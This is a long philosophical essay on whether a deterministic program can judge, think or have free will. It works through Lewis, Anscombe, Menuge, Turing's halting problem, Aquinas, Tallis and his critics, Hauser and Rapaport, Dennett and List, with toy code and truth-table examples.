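To show that a determined system can't even *judge*, an incompatibilist must show that determinism rules out responding to reasons. The usual way to do this is the argument from reason, whose best-known version is in *Miracles* (1947) by C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer. Lewis was attacking naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, but the same reasoning applies to programs.

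It depends on two senses of "because", which Lewis illustrated in a later edition. Grandfather is ill *because* he ate lobster yesterday, and here the word gives a cause. Grandfather must be ill *because* he hasn't got up yet, and here it gives a ground, since staying in bed is evidence of the illness and didn't produce it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. To judge that something is so is to accept it because one sees that the grounds support it.
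2. In a deterministic system, earlier physical causes completely explain each state.
3. If physical causes completely explain a state, the grounds play no part in explaining it.
4. So no state of a deterministic system is a judgment.

If that is right, naturalists undermine themselves whenever they argue for naturalism. Lucas used the same reasoning against determinists in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). If determinism is true, he argued, then determinists defend it only because their heredity and surroundings make them, and nobody has reason to treat what they say as an argument. Neither version depends on whether the thinker could have thought otherwise, since a belief produced by chance would be no better grounded than a determined one.

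Anscombe criticised Lewis's argument at a meeting of the Oxford Socratic Club in 1948 for treating all physical causes as if they were like delirium or wishful thinking. We distrust beliefs that come from delirium because we know it tends to produce false ones, but we don't know this about brain processes in general. More importantly, she held that a causal explanation and a justification answer different questions. We examine the argument for a conclusion to find out whether it is justified, and look for causes to find out how someone came to believe it. Even a complete account of the causes doesn't settle whether the conclusion is justified. In response, Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. Anscombe thought his argument was bad even though, as Kenny's lecture shows, she was not a compatibilist herself.

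Her reply defeats the claim that determinism would make every argument worthless, but it doesn't fully answer premise 1. A man who bangs his head and wakes up convinced of Pythagoras's theorem has a true belief, and the theorem has a proof, but he hasn't judged anything, because the proof had nothing to do with his coming to believe it. In his revised chapter, Lewis concentrates on this gap and argues that a thinker has to believe a conclusion because of the grounds for it.

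Premise 3 fails. A program might read two dates and print "covered" if the wages arrive before the rent goes out. If the wages arrive on Thursday and the rent goes out on Friday, a complete account of the program's voltages would explain why it prints "covered". But the order of the dates also helped determine that output, since the program would not print it if someone swapped them. The bang on the head was not sensitive to the proof in this way. So a conclusion can have a full physical explanation and still depend on its grounds, because the physical process may be what makes it depend on them.

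Lewis could reply that the programmer, not the program, saw that the order of the dates matters. This objection is fair, but it has little to do with determinism. It raises the questions of what the program's states are about and whether being sensitive to a ground is ever enough for recognising it as one.

Bourke, in *Freedom and Thought*, tries to connect thinking with freedom more directly. He claims that thought presupposes the concept of free will, along with those of truth, belief and meaning. His main example is what he calls radical interpretation, in which someone tries to understand a remark by a person whose outlook is so foreign that no shared vocabulary helps. The interpreter may have to revise her own beliefs and values to succeed, and Bourke thinks she can do this only by making choices that are self-reflective, inventive and rational. He allows that an algorithm could mimic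 the understanding of more ordinary new sentences, but he writes that an automated selection is obviously unfree.

Bourke's account does not support premise 4 of the original argument, that a step fixed by rules is not free. He writes that the circumstances of the world necessitate all of a person's decisions, but that some of those decisions are still free because the circumstances include her own self-conscious thoughts. He holds that an automated procedure is unfree because it has no point of view, and he ties having a point of view to consciousness. He also considers whether changes like the interpreter's could happen mindlessly. If they could, only consciousness would distinguish the interpreter from the mechanism, whether or not laws fixed the changes.

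### Insight into a rule of logic

In the most recent version of the case, *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) argues that language models can find truths but lack insight into them, meaning that they don't understand *why* those truths hold. His example is modus ponens, the rule that "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P". He grants that a model trained on enough good reasoning can learn the rule and perhaps use it to check other people's reasoning.

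He gives three reasons to deny it insight. First, if the model had been trained on bad reasoning, the same method would have taught it a fallacy, such as inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". It is therefore right only by accident, like a stopped clock read at the correct time. Second, a logic student who has followed the proof will keep the rule through months of exposure to fallacies, whereas retraining would soon remove it from the model. Third, he cites Searle to argue that the model processes symbols without knowing what they mean.

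The stopped clock is a poor comparison, because it shows the same time whatever the time is, while what a model learns depends on what people give it. Children can also learn fallacies from bad teachers. The second reason does fit a system that has nothing to go on except the frequency of examples, but programs can do better than that. Menuge mentions truth tables as one way in which a student may gain insight, and a few lines of code can fill one in:

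| P | Q | If P then Q | Modus ponens: if (if P then Q) and P, then Q | The fallacy: if (if P then Q) and Q, then P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | false | true | true | true |

A program that accepts a rule only if its truth-table column contains no "false" will accept modus ponens and reject the fallacy, however many bad examples anyone shows it. Every pair of statements falls into one of the table's four rows, so checking four cases covers infinitely many pairs. This also counters Menuge's further claim that a physical system can know only that a rule has worked so far.

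If Menuge replied that the program doesn't understand what "true" means, or why four rows are enough, he would be left with only his third reason, which repeats the argument from aboutness. Lewis, whom he quotes, said of a simple axiom about equality, "I see that it 'must' be so." It is hard to say what this seeing adds to a correct check, apart from consciousness or understanding, and neither Lewis nor Menuge shows that it requires freedom from earlier causes.

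### Getting out of a loop

Menuge's other main argument concerns freedom. The index of a colleague's book contained the entries "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". Readers who follow these instructions soon notice the loop and stop. A computer with instructions of the same form would continue until a user or the operating system intervened. Menuge infers that people have "meta-insight", an awareness of where their instructions are leading, and the free will to abandon them.

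The toy program with three topics can test this. Suppose that it always moves to the next topic, from horses (0) to prime numbers (1) to lunch (2) and back to horses. Left alone, it goes round for ever. Now let it keep a list of the topics it has visited:

```
topic = 0
visited = an empty list
repeat:
    if topic is in visited: print "loop found" and stop
    add topic to visited
    topic = the remainder when topic + 1 is divided by 3
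```

It visits 0, 1 and 2, returns to 0, finds 0 on the list, and stops, all without a random draw or outside intervention. The result "loop found" is certain to be correct because each topic depends only on the one before it, so a single repetition proves that the topics would repeat forever.

The program detects that *part* of its state has recurred. Its complete state, which includes the list, is never the same twice. If the complete state of a deterministic program did recur, with no new input, the program could not detect this, because it would do what it had done the time before. Human readers also rely on memory, and a reader who forgot each index entry on turning the page would be as stuck as the computer.

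Menuge anticipates programs of this kind. He calls the looping program M and the part that detects loops E, and he grants that E may work in many cases. Following an argument that Lucas published in 1961, he replies that a machine is defined by its instructions, so M together with E is a different machine, M*. The success of M* doesn't show that M could become aware of its loop. M* may also have loops of its own, which only a further addition could catch, and so on without end. He contrasts this with a conscious being, which can reflect on its own performance without acquiring an extra part.

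The toy case has no such regress, because M* always stops by its fourth check and so has no loop for a further detector to find. The claim about identity is no more convincing. Someone who learns what a vicious circle is gains a way of detecting one, but we don't say they have become a different person. Menuge replies that consciousness has no separable parts, but a reader would already have to accept that to accept the argument. Turing had already described machines that observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs. He asked how a machine's rules could change if they completely describe what it does. He answered that learning changes only rules of a lesser kind, and compared this with the Constitution of the United States.

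Menuge also argues that people can disobey instructions, as drivers do when they ignore speed limit signs, so their instructions don't define them as a machine's do. Turing distinguished "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, from "laws of behaviour", such as squeaking when pinched, and this argument confuses the two. A driver who ignores a sign breaks a rule of conduct but not a law of behaviour. In terms of *s'* = *f*(*s*, *x*), the sign is part of the input *x*, and a program can also ignore an instruction in its input. To defy *f* itself, a person would have to break whatever laws govern the brain, and speeding is not evidence that anyone does.

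His remaining evidence comes from psychology. He cites a 2002 experiment in which people who reinterpreted disturbing pictures in a neutral way reacted less strongly than when they attended to their feelings. He also cites the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz, who taught patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to shift their attention when they felt the urge to check a lock again, and found changes in their brains after ten weeks. These results are good evidence that deliberate attention has effects, but they don't bear on whether the decision to attend had earlier causes.

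### What the halting problem forbids

Turing proved in 1936 that there are questions about loops that no program can answer. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program would halt on any given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

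The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows checkers that are right about many programs and give no answer about the rest. The list in the toy program is a simple checker of this kind. It would be useless for a program that counts up from 0 forever, because that program never halts or repeats itself.

People don't obviously do better. Menuge concedes that anyone could fail with instructions as complicated as the US tax code, and people can fail with much shorter ones too. A beginner could write a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach and Euler discussed whether such a number exists in 1742, and for more than two and a half centuries afterwards no mathematician could say whether the program would halt.

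Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, argued that human minds escape limits of this kind, because for any given machine we can identify a truth that it can't establish. Turing had considered the idea in 1950 and replied that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. We may feel superior when we catch one machine in an error, but another machine could catch it too, and nobody can outdo all machines at once. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied the same kind of argument to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everybody else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude from this that he doesn't think.

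## Arguments that join aboutness to freedom

Other philosophers think that aboutness and freedom are connected, although Searle's argument uses only the first and van Inwagen's only the second. Only something that actually pushes or heats a stone can affect it, but a person may act because of next year's election or a city that never existed. On this view, people are free because they can think about things that are not there. Anyone who adds that programs have no such thoughts of their own can conclude that programs are not free and do not think.

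### An intellect that can think of all things

The oldest argument of this kind is in *De Anima* ("On the Soul"), which Aristotle wrote in the fourth century BC. In the fourth chapter of Book III, he argues that because the intellect thinks all things, it must be "unmixed" with any of them, a word he takes from the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras. Before it thinks, it is nothing in particular, only a capacity to think, and it has no bodily organ in the way that sight has the eye. Thomas Aquinas took up the argument in the thirteenth century. The version in his *Summa Theologiae* runs roughly as follows:

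1. The intellect can know every kind of body.
2. To know a thing is to receive its form, which is what makes it the kind of thing it is.
3. A receiver must lack the nature of what it receives.
4. So the intellect does not have the nature of any body.
5. Nor does it work through a bodily organ, because the organ's own nature would get in the way.

A computer is a body and works through bodily parts, so if the argument is sound, no computer has an intellect, whatever program it runs. The same would be true of a brain, and Aquinas accepted this. He thought that people need bodily organs to supply mental images, which is why an injury can stop someone from thinking, but that no organ does the thinking. Evidence that brain damage impairs thought therefore doesn't refute him.

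The first premise concerns freedom of range, but Aristotle also connects aboutness with freedom of direction. Earlier in *De Anima*, he says that people can think when they want to, but can see something only if it is there. His reason is that knowledge is of universals, such as what all triangles have in common, and these are in a way already in the soul. Aquinas added that general ideas leave room for choice. A sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it must run away, but a builder with the general idea of a house can build a square one or a round one, since the idea fits both.

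Aquinas supports premise 3 with two examples. A fever leaves a bitter coating on a patient's tongue, so even sweet things taste bitter. A liquid in a tinted glass vase seems to have the colour of the glass. In both cases, a quality already present interferes with receiving other qualities.

Aristotle's own account of touch provides a counterexample. Flesh has a temperature, yet we can still feel heat and cold. He observes that we fail to notice only what is as warm as we are. So a receiver with a nature of its own might fail to sense only what matches it. If thinking worked the same way, an intellect made of nerve tissue might have trouble thinking about nerve tissue, but it could still think about rivers and horses.

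A more serious problem is that receiving something need not mean taking on its qualities. Aristotle said that the senses receive form without matter, as wax takes the shape of a signet ring without its gold. A code doesn't even need to copy the shape. A digital image can store a patch of pure red as three numbers, 255, 0 and 0, without turning the memory chip red. A chip that was already red could store the same numbers, just as a computer with silicon chips can store a textbook on silicon.

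Aquinas could answer that chips and ink don't know anything. That may be right, but not because they share a nature with what they record. He would also have to explain why premise 3 applies only to bodies. The intellect can think about intellects, including itself, so without a restriction the premise would imply that it lacks the nature of an intellect. Aristotle asked how the intellect can think of itself, and answered that where there is no matter, the thinker and the thing thought are the same. This exempts immaterial things from the premise, but gives no reason to apply it to bodies that use a code.

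Aristotle has a second reason for separating the intellect from the body. A very loud noise leaves us less able to hear a faint one, whereas thinking about something highly intelligible leaves us better able to think about less intelligible things. This distinguishes thinking from hearing, but not from everything that bodies do, because multiplying two large numbers doesn't make a calculator any worse at multiplying small ones.

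Aquinas has a better argument, from generality. A drawing of a triangle has particular angles, but the thought of a triangle in general does not. He held that whatever a bodily organ receives is particular, like the drawing, so no bodily organ could contain a general thought. But a rule can be general too. A program can accept any three lengths where the longest is shorter than the other two combined. That rule applies to triangles of every shape and has no angles itself. *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* argues instead that thought processes such as adding and squaring are determinate, while the physical is indeterminate. That argument concerns what could give a physical state its content and does not involve freedom.

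The builder's general idea does not establish freedom either. It leaves open whether the house will be square or round, but the example does not rule out that the builder's plot of land, budget and taste in houses together determine the shape.

### Tallis and the virtual outside

Raymond Tallis also thinks that aboutness sets people apart from nature, but he rejects an immaterial mind separate from the body. He presented his case in his 2021 book, *Freedom: An Impossible Reality*, and the journal *Human Affairs* published a symposium on it in 2022. His reply to the contributors, *Freedom. An Impossible Reality*, summarises the argument and answers their objections.

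Tallis's argument begins with seeing. When a woman sees a cup, light from it enters her eyes and sets off activity in her brain. Tallis agrees that she could not see without this activity, but he denies that it *is* the seeing. She sees the cup as something over there, separate from her, and the cup is present to her although she is not present to the cup. In *Free will*, a shorter statement for general readers, Tallis adds that causal laws might cover the light getting into the brain, but not "the gaze looking out".

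The separation is harder to describe in physical terms when the object is absent. Tallis, at his desk, might remember that his wallet is somewhere in the kitchen. The wallet is thirty feet from his body, but it makes no sense to ask how many feet separate it from his thought. People also share their thoughts through language, calendars and institutions. Tallis believes that by doing so they have built a "virtual outside", a standpoint from which they can act on nature instead of merely being part of its course.

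Tallis connects aboutness with freedom through possibilities. He holds that nature contains only what is actual, and that a possibility exists only while someone entertains it. His main example is a trip he makes to London to argue at a meeting for better stroke services. Walking downstairs and sitting on a train obey the laws of physics, but he does them for the sake of something that doesn't yet exist and that he can describe only in general terms. He thinks nothing in nature happens this way.

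Tallis offers science as further evidence. When Robert Boyle investigated gases in the seventeenth century, he could change the pressure and observe the volume, or change the volume and observe the pressure. Boyle therefore decided which change would count as the cause. Tallis concludes that people who can isolate nature's regularities like this, and use them for their own ends, can't be wholly subject to those regularities.

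### Compatible with what?

Tallis calls himself a compatibilist, although he also believes that more than one future is really open to us. He can say both because, as Tartaglia points out in *The Ontology of Freedom*, he means only that freedom is compatible with the "habits" of nature. These are the regular ways in which the world behaves whether or not anybody studies it, and Tallis distinguishes them from the laws that scientists write down. He accepts that the habits are unbroken. We depend on them, since nobody could walk to the shops if the laws of motion sometimes failed. But he doesn't think people could be free if everything they did were determined, so he is not a compatibilist in the usual sense.

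Steward (2022), in *Libertarianism in Disguise*, makes the same complaint and explains why unbreakable laws don't amount to determinism. She imagines a world with a single law, that anything red turns green after ten seconds and red again ten seconds later. Everything else is chaos. Nothing breaks the law, but it leaves most events undecided. Determinism requires that the laws and the present state of the world leave only one possible future. Steward thinks Tallis is really a libertarian, which in this debate means someone who holds that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. She is one too, so she means this as a correction, not a refutation.

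Tallis writes that he is "almost inclined to agree", but he has two reservations. If everything consists of the same kinds of particles, laws about particles might cover every event after all. And if the laws did leave gaps, he doubts that the gaps would help, because a region of chaos would give an agent little to work with. He describes his view as either a compatibilism with a slightly weakened determinism or a weakened libertarianism, and suggests that the choice may be a matter of definition.

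The second reservation doesn't count against Steward's point, because the chaos was a feature of her imaginary world. Her argument requires only that our own laws leave more than one future open. The choice is also more than a matter of definition. When Tallis reaches for his train ticket, his arm moves. If nature's habits and the earlier state of the world settle that movement, he could not have done anything else, however many possibilities he had in mind. If they don't, the physical world is not deterministic, and Steward has described his position correctly. The virtual outside doesn't give him a third option, because his arm is part of the physical world.

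Tartaglia raises the same difficulty with a choice between tea and coffee. Suppose possibilities exist only for minds, and a person thinks of two possible futures, one with tea and one with coffee. Nature's habits might still lead to the tea whatever the person thinks, and Tallis himself says that a future contrary to those habits will never come about. Tartaglia suggests that the argument could succeed if everyday experience, in which both drinks are plainly available, had priority over the scientific picture of the world. But he notes that Tallis usually writes as though nature has priority.

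### Can a creature discover the laws it obeys?

Steward also questions the argument from science. Tallis had asked in his book how consciousness could stand far enough outside nature to discover that it was nothing more than brain activity. Steward replies that this is only a rhetorical question and that she sees no difficulty in principle. She asks why creatures could not discover some of the regularities they are entirely subject to. Like Tallis, she doesn't believe that deterministic processes produce everything we do, but she doesn't think the existence of science disproves it.

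Her objection is a good one. A program could record how hot its own chip became under different workloads and print a formula relating the two. The program would still be subject to the regularity that the formula describes. Tallis could say that the program had discovered nothing because it understood nothing, but then his case would depend on the program's lack of understanding rather than on any conflict between discovering a law and obeying it.

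Steward's other objection is that Tallis exaggerates when he writes that actions have their roots outside the natural world. She thinks action is rooted in our capacity to imagine possibilities, and that this capacity evolved. Some animals may have simpler versions of it. She mentions New Caledonian crows, which can work out how to use one tool to release another and so get food.

Tallis answers that human possibilities are different because people think of them explicitly as possibilities, discuss them with others and write them in diaries. He borrows Wittgenstein's observation that we say a dog is afraid its master may beat it, but not that the dog is afraid its master may beat it tomorrow. He concedes that some animals may have a margin of freedom, but considers it so much smaller than ours that it is different in kind. This reply concerns how much people differ from crows, and Steward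 had already agreed that the gap is huge. A capacity can also be unique to one species without being outside nature.

### Clark on virtual and actual distance

In *Jail Break*, Clark (2022), a defender of naturalism, makes the most direct challenge to the idea of a virtual outside. He agrees that people imagine possibilities, choose among them and act on the result, and he accepts that in doing so they operate at a virtual distance from the world. But he denies that they are at any *actual* distance from their brains. Imagining takes place in the brain, so someone could have imagined different possibilities only if their brain had been in a different physical state.

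Clark thinks that when he considers whether a universal basic income would work, his reasons and the rules of inference explain his conclusion better than a list of brain events could. He thinks both explanations can be correct, at different levels. He also doubts that anyone should want the freedom Tallis defends. If Clark could have reached a different conclusion with exactly the same evidence, goals and reasoning, something else would have made the difference. He would rather be able to reach a different conclusion when somebody gives him a better argument, and determinism allows that.

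In response, Tallis repeats that if thoughts were only electrical and chemical events in the brain, it is hard to see how anyone could have found this out. He adds that nobody has a naturalistic account of intentionality, or even an idea of what one would be like. He says that a debate about basic income, which draws on history and on ideas about what people ought to do, has left the laws of physics and chemistry "long behind". He also argues that a person remembers and plans, whereas a brain at a given time is confined to that time.

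This last remark confuses the time at which a state exists with the time it is about. Tallis's thought about next week's meeting takes place now, as his brain activity does. The same applies to the debate about basic income. Neurons are not economic or historical, but neither is the ink in a book about Britain's economic history. Tallis would presumably reply that the ink has only derived intentionality. This is a serious reply, but it takes us back to the question of where original intentionality comes from, and it doesn't show that having it would free anybody from earlier causes.

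Tallis is right that nobody has fully explained intentionality. Clark argues that the lack of an explanation today doesn't prove that intentionality is outside nature, and he calls that inference an argument from ignorance. Tallis admits in his reply that he can't explain free will or the intentional consciousness that makes it possible, and he protests that something can be inexplicable and still be real. That is true, but Clark denies that intentionality is independent of the brain, not that it is real.

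Tallis's best answer to Clark is about the self. Tallis's trip to London grew out of his career as a doctor, his impatience with poor services and perhaps the treatment of a relative who had a stroke, not out of a single chain of events leading back from the train. He chose much of this, and his choices shaped the person who made later ones. This describes well what makes the trip *his*. A compatibilist could accept all of it, however, because a history can shape a person in this way even if each stage had sufficient causes.

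Halák, in *On the Importance of a Human-Scale Breadth of View*, finds Tallis's main case for free agency convincing, but he also doubts that our distance from our surroundings puts us outside them. He observes that this distance depends on supports within the world, such as language and shared calendars, and that it shrinks to almost nothing when we are very ill or asleep. Tallis accepts that agency grows out of the world, but he maintains that as it develops, it acts on nature increasingly from outside.

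### Whether the argument applies to computers

Tallis writes about human freedom and doesn't use the argument to prove that programs can't think. He comes closest in his answer to Clark, who mentioned a science of how "neural and artificial systems" represent the world. Tallis objects that no artificial system is conscious, so we would learn little from a science that covered such systems about the consciousness that free will requires. He also distinguishes representation from presence. A pool may reflect a cloud, but the cloud is not present to the pool. Someone could say the same about a camera and the computer connected to it.

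A critic who wants to apply the argument to programs has to supply the missing steps. The critic could argue that thinking about absent or possible things requires intentional consciousness, and that programs can't think about such things because they have none. Freedom plays no part in this argument. If the premises are true, programs couldn't think about such things even if their steps were completely undetermined.

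The critic also can't use Tallis to argue that a program doesn't think on the grounds that its hardware obeys the laws of physics. Tallis says that our bodies must follow nature's habits too, and he thinks we are free anyway. In his account, freedom depends on aboutness and not the other way round, so proving that a program is unfree would not show that its states are about nothing.

In *Algorithmic Control of Movement in Time*, Eldred (2022) draws a related contrast between free mental movement in "three-dimensional time" and the one-dimensional, linear time of what he calls the cyberworld. A program's steps do happen one after another, but a program can also keep a record of what it did yesterday and a schedule for tomorrow, and consult them in any order. A critic can deny that the entries are *about* yesterday and tomorrow for the program. But the order of the steps doesn't settle that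 question, since a person's thoughts also come one after another.

### Imagining a world without war

The third argument, from *On Artificial Intelligence & Free Will*, a post on Springer Nature's research community site, is meant to get from aboutness to freedom in a single step. The post starts from Lovelace's objection, then gives the example of an intelligent puppet. Even if the puppet thought of a clever way to move its arms, it could not use the idea, because the puppeteer's strings control them. The post concludes that intelligence is useless without free will, and holds that the kind of free will worth having is incompatible with determinism.

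The puppet example does not support that conclusion. The puppet's intelligence is useless because the strings move its arms regardless of what it thinks. Determinism doesn't imply that our thinking is bypassed in this way, since an idea can be among the causes that move a deterministic agent's arm.

The post then looks for a human ability that might escape determinism, and finds one in what the philosopher Edmund Husserl called the *noema*. This is the object of a thought, just as the thinker thinks of it. Husserl distinguished it from the *noesis*, the act of thinking. When Oedipus thinks of the queen and when he thinks of his mother, he is thinking of the same woman, but the noema is different. Scholars disagree about whether Husserl meant a special kind of object or something closer to what we have been calling content. The argument runs into the same problem either way:

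1. If determinism is true, earlier causes determine the actual world, including its wars.
2. Someone in this world can imagine a world without war.
3. The world without war is not part of the actual world.
4. So the world without war, as the person imagines it, is not a determined state.

The conclusion is true in the sense that nothing has determined that there will be a world without war, because on the argument's assumptions there isn't one. But determinism is a claim about what happens in the actual world. The imagined world doesn't happen, while the act of imagining it does, and earlier causes might have made that act inevitable.

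The description of the distant past that we called *P*, together with the laws of nature *L*, could entail "At noon she imagines a world without war" without entailing "There is a world without war". That they don't entail the second statement is no evidence that they fail to entail the first. If it were, any false belief, such as a child's belief in Santa Claus, would refute determinism. Clark doesn't discuss noemata, but his reply to Tallis applies here too. She could have imagined something else at noon only if her brain had been in a different state.

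A chess program makes the distinction easier to see. Suppose that it is playing White and is deciding between two moves. It counts a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9, and it works out what Black might do next:

| White's move | Black's reply | White's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn with the queen | Capture the queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Take a pawn with the queen | Overlook the capture | +1 |
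| Retreat the queen | Make a safe move | 0 |
| Retreat the queen | Leave a pawn undefended, so that White can win it | +1 |

The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Taking the pawn therefore scores −8 and retreating scores 0, so the program retreats. It does so because it gave a low score to a position that never occurs on the board, the one in which White has lost its queen. Rules determined the evaluation, and if we ran the program again from the same state, it would evaluate the same positions and make the same move.

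The post describes the noema's escape from determinism as a "numerical and set transcendence" over actual physical states, which presumably means that we can imagine more states of affairs than ever exist, including some that never will. A chess program likewise considers more positions than ever occur in the game. If each side always had thirty legal moves, a program looking three moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately, would examine 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930 sequences of moves. The game could follow only three of them, one of each length, but the program's rules would require it to examine them all.

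A defender of the argument could object that the program's states have only derived intentionality, so it doesn't imagine anything and the positions are not noemata for it. That may be true, and the chess example doesn't prove otherwise. But the argument still fails, because an undetermined object doesn't imply an undetermined act in people either. The woman who imagines a world without war has whatever original intentionality humans have, and earlier causes might still have determined that she would imagine it.

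## The case that a deterministic program can think

The claim that programs can think needs a positive argument, because it could be false even if every argument against it fails. The shortest such argument concerns a pocket calculator.

### A calculator called Cal

Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, publish a debate they held at a philosophy conference in Chicago in 1991. Larry Hauser, the critic of Searle's first-person test, calls his calculator Cal and argues:

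1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Few people believe the conclusion that calculators think, but it seems to follow from the premises, and both premises look obvious. Someone doing sums in her head is thinking, and everybody says that calculators add and multiply. Hauser also finds it ironic that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because they lacked abilities such as arithmetic, while critics now deny that computers have minds because they lack emotions and sensations, which animals have.

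Critics usually reply that "calculates" means different things in the two premises. On this view, what Cal does only resembles calculation, because real calculation requires something more, such as autonomy. Hauser replies that critics must apply the same standard to people. If the evidence for autonomy is each person's inner sense of being free, nobody can know that anyone else is autonomous, and so nobody can know that anyone else thinks. If the inner sense is not good evidence, we can't even know these things about ourselves. Yet Hauser is far surer that he and other people have beliefs than of any theory on which free will excludes determinism.

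This dilemma is weaker than it looks. We can be sure that people think without knowing everything that thinking requires, just as people were sure there was water in their wells long before anyone knew that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Autonomy might be one of the requirements we don't yet know about. But a critic who says that thinking requires autonomy needs evidence for it, as chemists had for the composition of water. Hauser adds that the critic would have to show both that some human acts are free in the strong sense and that no computer's acts are.

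William Rapaport, a computer scientist, agrees with Hauser about autonomy. If "computers can only do what we tell them" means that their physical make-up limits what they can do, he thinks the same is true of us. If it means that they never do anything unexpected, it is false even of calculators. On many models, entering 3, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly gives 9, 27, 81 and so on, a way of working out powers that the instructions often don't mention.

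Rapaport objects instead to the premise that calculating is thinking. "Thinking" can mean having at least one mental ability, and he accepts that Cal thinks in this minimal sense, though he finds that unexciting. In what he calls the maximal sense, it means having all or most mental abilities. That is roughly what a machine needs to pass Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Cal would fail this test, though a person who is hopeless at sums could pass it. Cal can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer, and Rapaport doubts that it knows what adding is.

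Rapaport treats thinking as a matter of degree and asks how simple a device can be and still think at all. He imagines a calculator that adds only 2 and 3. Another example, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. Rapaport suspects that the boundary lies between devices that execute a program and things that record results, such as the cardboard or a book of tables, but he isn't certain.

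Hauser answers that a difference in degree does not change what a word means. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, but both contain water in the same sense. His cat knows where her food bowl is but could never pass Turing's test, so a standard that excludes Cal for failing the test also excludes the cat. He argues that the minimal claim is not trivial, because Searle and the philosopher Fred Dretske both deny that calculators really add.

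Hauser is right about the word "thinking", but his argument proves less than its conclusion suggests, because people who defend thinking programs usually want to credit them with more than one ability. The premise that Cal calculates is also disputable. Rapaport holds that anything that executes an algorithm for arithmetic is calculating. Searle would say that Cal only produces numerals, which people use to calculate. The two sides have no agreed test for whether a machine has a mental state.

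### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed such a test in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he considered systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He calls this way of predicting a system "the intentional stance".

One could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what its designers built it to do, which he calls the design stance. An opponent usually has too little time or knowledge for either, so she takes the intentional stance. She assumes that the program wants to win, knows the rules and can tell where the pieces are, and she asks what a sensible player would do in its position. Dennett estimates that this usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that he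 sometimes extends the intentional stance even to a thermostat.

For Dennett, any system that we can usefully and extensively predict in this way *is* a believer. Determinism doesn't prevent a program from having beliefs in this sense, but utterly random behaviour would, because we couldn't use the stance to predict it.

This view seems to make belief depend on who is predicting. The opponent needs to treat the chess program as a believer, but a patient programmer could work out each move from the code. It would be strange if the program believed its queen was in danger when the opponent was predicting its moves, but not when the programmer was. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection that applies to people too. Extraterrestrials might be able to predict our behavior by computing all the physical causes at work in our bodies, without mentioning our beliefs.

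According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered that such beings would miss something real. They might correctly predict that a committee member's arm will go up at noon without noticing that calling out "aye" would have had the same effect on the motion. Both are votes in favour, which a description of muscles and air leaves out.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every data point. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, printed in six versions. In each row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, forming five black bars, but he added random noise, more in some versions than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, the bars are a real pattern, because describing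 them and listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits.

Suppose describing the bars takes 100 bits. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, because ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 dots. With 9 wrong dots, the description takes 100 + 90 = 190 bits. With 80 wrong dots, it takes 100 + 800 = 900 bits and saves nothing, though more efficient codes can handle more noise. In Dennett's noisiest picture, mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. He therefore doubts that the picture still has the pattern, even though the same program printed it.

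The shorter description is possible whether or not anyone thinks of it. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, readers might never notice the bars, but the bars would still be in the data. Similarly, the pattern in the chess program's moves is still there even when the programmer can predict those moves from the code.

Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstract points rather than pieces of matter. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost is just as well defined, but useless. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and he thinks we should take beliefs seriously for a similar reason. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this view is. He proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program could faithfully interpret its physical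 states as that pattern.

Dennett has a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. But he hasn't answered Searle, who could agree that the Chinese room's replies fit the pattern of a Chinese speaker's beliefs and still deny that anything in the room understands Chinese. The dots show that a pattern can be real, but they don't show that having a belief is just having the right pattern. Dennett claims only that his view of beliefs is "quite possibly right".

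### List's three conditions for free will

A system could have beliefs without being free. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, draws on Dennett's work to argue that a deterministic program could have free will as well. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
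- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List thinks these conditions match how courts and ordinary people judge people. A judge holds someone responsible for a planned crime but not for harm they caused while sleepwalking. She doesn't ask whether the planner broke the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed their character.

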